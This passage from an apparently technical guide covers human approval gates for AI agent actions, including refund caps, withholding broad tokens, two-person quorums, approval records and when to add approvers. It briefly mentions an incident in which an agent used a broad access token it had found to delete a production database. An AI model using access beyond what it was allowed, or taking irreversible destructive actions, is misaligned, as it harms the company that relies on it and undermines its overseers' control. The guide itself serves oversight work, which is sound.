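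Caps have to cover totals as well as single actions. A $50 limit per refund does little if the agent can issue a thousand refunds overnight.

### Keeping the action away from the agent

The company can also forbid the agent from performing an action, even with approval. In *Set up two-party approvals*, the payment processor Stripe describes rules that can either hold an action for a reviewer or block it.

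*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate in which the software first refuses any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and asks a person only about the rest.

Withholding the password or token that the action needs is safer still, because the ban then doesn't depend on a well-written rule. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access to Railway. The token that the agent found at PocketOS had the broadest, which covers everything in an account, but Railway also offers tokens limited to one environment within a project. The agent could not have deleted the production database with a token for only the test environment.

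If the agent can't delete production tables, an engineer has to do it by hand. If the company deletes tables six times a year and each deletion takes 15 minutes, that is 90 minutes a year, probably less than it would take to build and test a quorum. But the engineer could still delete the wrong table, by mistake or on purpose.

### Four actions, four arrangements

The harm figures below are assumptions, and another company's could be very different:

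| Action | Assumed harm if it is wrong | Arrangement for a first version |
|---|---|---|
| Open an internal ticket | A few minutes of someone's time | No gate, but the team gets a notification |
| Refund a customer up to $50 | $50, with a cap on the daily total | Single gate at first, then none below the cap |
| Pay a new payee | $8,000, possibly more than once | Two people approve the payee, then one approves each payment |
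| Delete a production table | $50,000 | Withheld from the agent, or two approvers if the agent must do it |

An internal ticket is easy to close, so holding it for approval would waste an approver's attention. AWS and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* both have a middle tier for actions like this, where the agent goes ahead and someone is notified. The guide also puts sending email in this tier, which seems too lenient, since nobody can reliably take back a message to a customer. A ticket needs a gate only if citing it lowers the number of approvals required elsewhere, as in Teleport's sample configuration.

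Stripe's default for refunds is close to the right starting point. When an agent uses a key that marks it as an agent, Stripe holds its refunds until a designated reviewer decides. Stripe calls this two-party approval because it counts the agent as one party, but it is a single gate because only one person decides. Even someone who runs a Stripe account alone can use it to check an agent.

A wrong $50 refund does far less harm than the $750 that would justify a review, but the first few hundred are still worth reviewing to learn how often the agent gets them wrong. After that, the company could use Stripe's amount condition to let small refunds through. It would also want to limit how many the agent can issue, because a customer who has tricked the agent once will probably try again. Stripe can require approval when requests come too fast, but it allows only one active rule per action, so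 the company should test how the two conditions combine.

The payment to a new payee is harder to decide. A loss of $8,000 is above the thresholds of $3,500 and $6,500 but far below $35,600, so honest errors alone justify a second approver only if bad requests are fairly common. The risk of fraud decides it in favor of a second approver, because a single approver could add their own account as the payee.

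The company can limit the extra work by requiring two people to approve a new payee and one to approve each later payment within a set limit. A supplier who receives 40 payments then needs the two-person check only once. Fireblocks, which makes software that businesses use to hold and transfer digital currency, works partly this way. According to its *Define Approval Quorums*, a quorum of administrators must approve any address added to the approved list, and any of them can refuse before the quorum is complete. The two-person check will be more useful if one approver phones the supplier on a number the company already had and the other compares the account details with the contract.

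For `orders_old`, the agent could propose renaming the table instead of deleting it, and one engineer could approve that. If the month-end invoicing job then fails, someone changes the name back. After two monthly runs without trouble, an engineer can delete the table by hand. Renaming frees no disk space, so the company pays for storage a little longer. Renaming also won't reveal whether the company has promised to keep the data for an auditor, so if the agent is to make the final deletion itself, one of the two approvers should be someone who knows about such promises.

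### A record that can hold a second approval

The easiest way to make a single gate permanent is to give each request one field called `approved_by`. A second approval then has nowhere to go, and every program that reads the field has to change. A list costs almost nothing extra at the start:

```json
{
  "action": "ALTER TABLE orders_old RENAME TO orders_old_unused",
  "requester": "asha",
  "policy_version": 3,
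  "required_approvals": 1,
  "allowed_roles": ["database_engineer"],
  "decisions": [
    {
      "person": "ben",
      "role": "database_engineer",
      "answer": "approve",
      "reason": "No job has read this table since March",
      "time": "2026-10-07T10:04:00Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

The test before the action runs can be the same for one approver or several:

```text
counted = different people who approved this exact action,
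          who are not the requester and who hold an allowed role

run the action if nobody has refused it
and counted >= required_approvals
```

Setting `required_approvals` to one creates a single gate, which Schrock treats as a quorum with one member. Teleport lets administrators set the number separately for each role, so a company could require two approvers for the database administrator role and one for every other role.

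The record of each decision should include the approver's role at the time, because people change jobs. If the company later wants a security reviewer to approve every deletion, it can check the old records to see how often one already did. AWS also recommends logging the reason for each decision.

Requiring more than one approval creates a new problem when people approve at the same time. Suppose a request needs two approvals, and Ben and Carla click "approve" at the same moment. If the database handles the two clicks separately, it may count only one approval each time and leave the request pending. Nobody can vote twice, so the request stays pending until it expires. The software can avoid this by locking the request while it adds a decision and counts the total.

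The rule about who must approve an action should be separate from the program that runs it. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep one policy for what approval an action needs and another for how to obtain it, and a company can replace the second without changing the final check. Their design handles only one decision source per gate, so anyone who expects to need a quorum has to add a way to count approvals. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) similarly separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to release it. It lets the organisation configure what happens after a timeout, and a first version should refuse the action.

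Pending requests keep the old value of `required_approvals`, so if the company raises the count after an incident, the gate should cancel those requests and have the agent resubmit them.

Other programs may treat one approval as final. ShoreGuard kept the same web address for approvals when it added the quorum. When a quorum is required, an early vote returns the code 202, and the vote that completes the quorum returns 200. Both codes signal success, so an older program that accepts any success code would act as if the requested rule were already in force. Programs should read the request's status instead.

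Finally, one person should not be able to lower the number of required approvals. Fireblocks requires its administrators' quorum for policy changes, and Stripe lets a company require approval for changes to its approval rules. A company with at least two administrators can require a second approval for such changes from the first day, even if a single gate covers everything else. These changes are rare, so the delay hardly matters, and they keep the code for a second approval in use.

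### When to raise the count

The company should decide before launch which results would make it add an approver, since afterwards any extra approval will look like a delay.

Fake bad requests that the gate sends as tests give the earliest warning. With 30 tests, an approver with a q of 0.20 would wrongly approve about six, and would approve 11 or more only about 3% of the time, so 11 wrong approvals is a reasonable alarm. Before adding a second person, the company should check whether its approvers fail the same tests. Suppose two of them see the same 30 requests and each approves six. They should have about one in common if their errors are independent, and three or four if the correlation is 0.5. Thirty tests are too few to distinguish these cases reliably, so the company has to keep adding results. If the overlap stays high, it should fix the approval page before adding a second person.

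Very short review times are another warning sign. If approvers typically take five seconds to approve a deletion, they aren't checking which jobs read from the table. A second approver in the same hurry would add little, so the company should first require approval for fewer actions and make approvers open the job list before they can approve. If review times stay short, it can add a second approver who has to check a different fact.

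The company can use records of harm found afterwards to replace its guesses with its own numbers. Suppose the gate held 2,000 requests in three months, 30 turned out to be bad, and approvers stopped 24 of those. The other six did an average of $4,000 of harm each. At the same prices and error rates as before, a second approver would be worth the cost if the average harm were above about $2,350 with independent errors, or above about $4,300 with a correlation of 0.5. The actual average of $4,000 falls between the two, so the decision depends on whether the approvers tend to make the same mistakes. That average also comes from only six cases, so one expensive mistake could change it completely.

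The company should also add a second approver, without waiting for data, when it raises the spending cap, gives the agent a new tool that can do something irreversible, or sees any sign that someone has used an approver's login without permission. It should do the same if one approver refuses a request, another approves it an hour later, and the first turns out to have been right, because this shows that the result for that type of action depends on who answers first.
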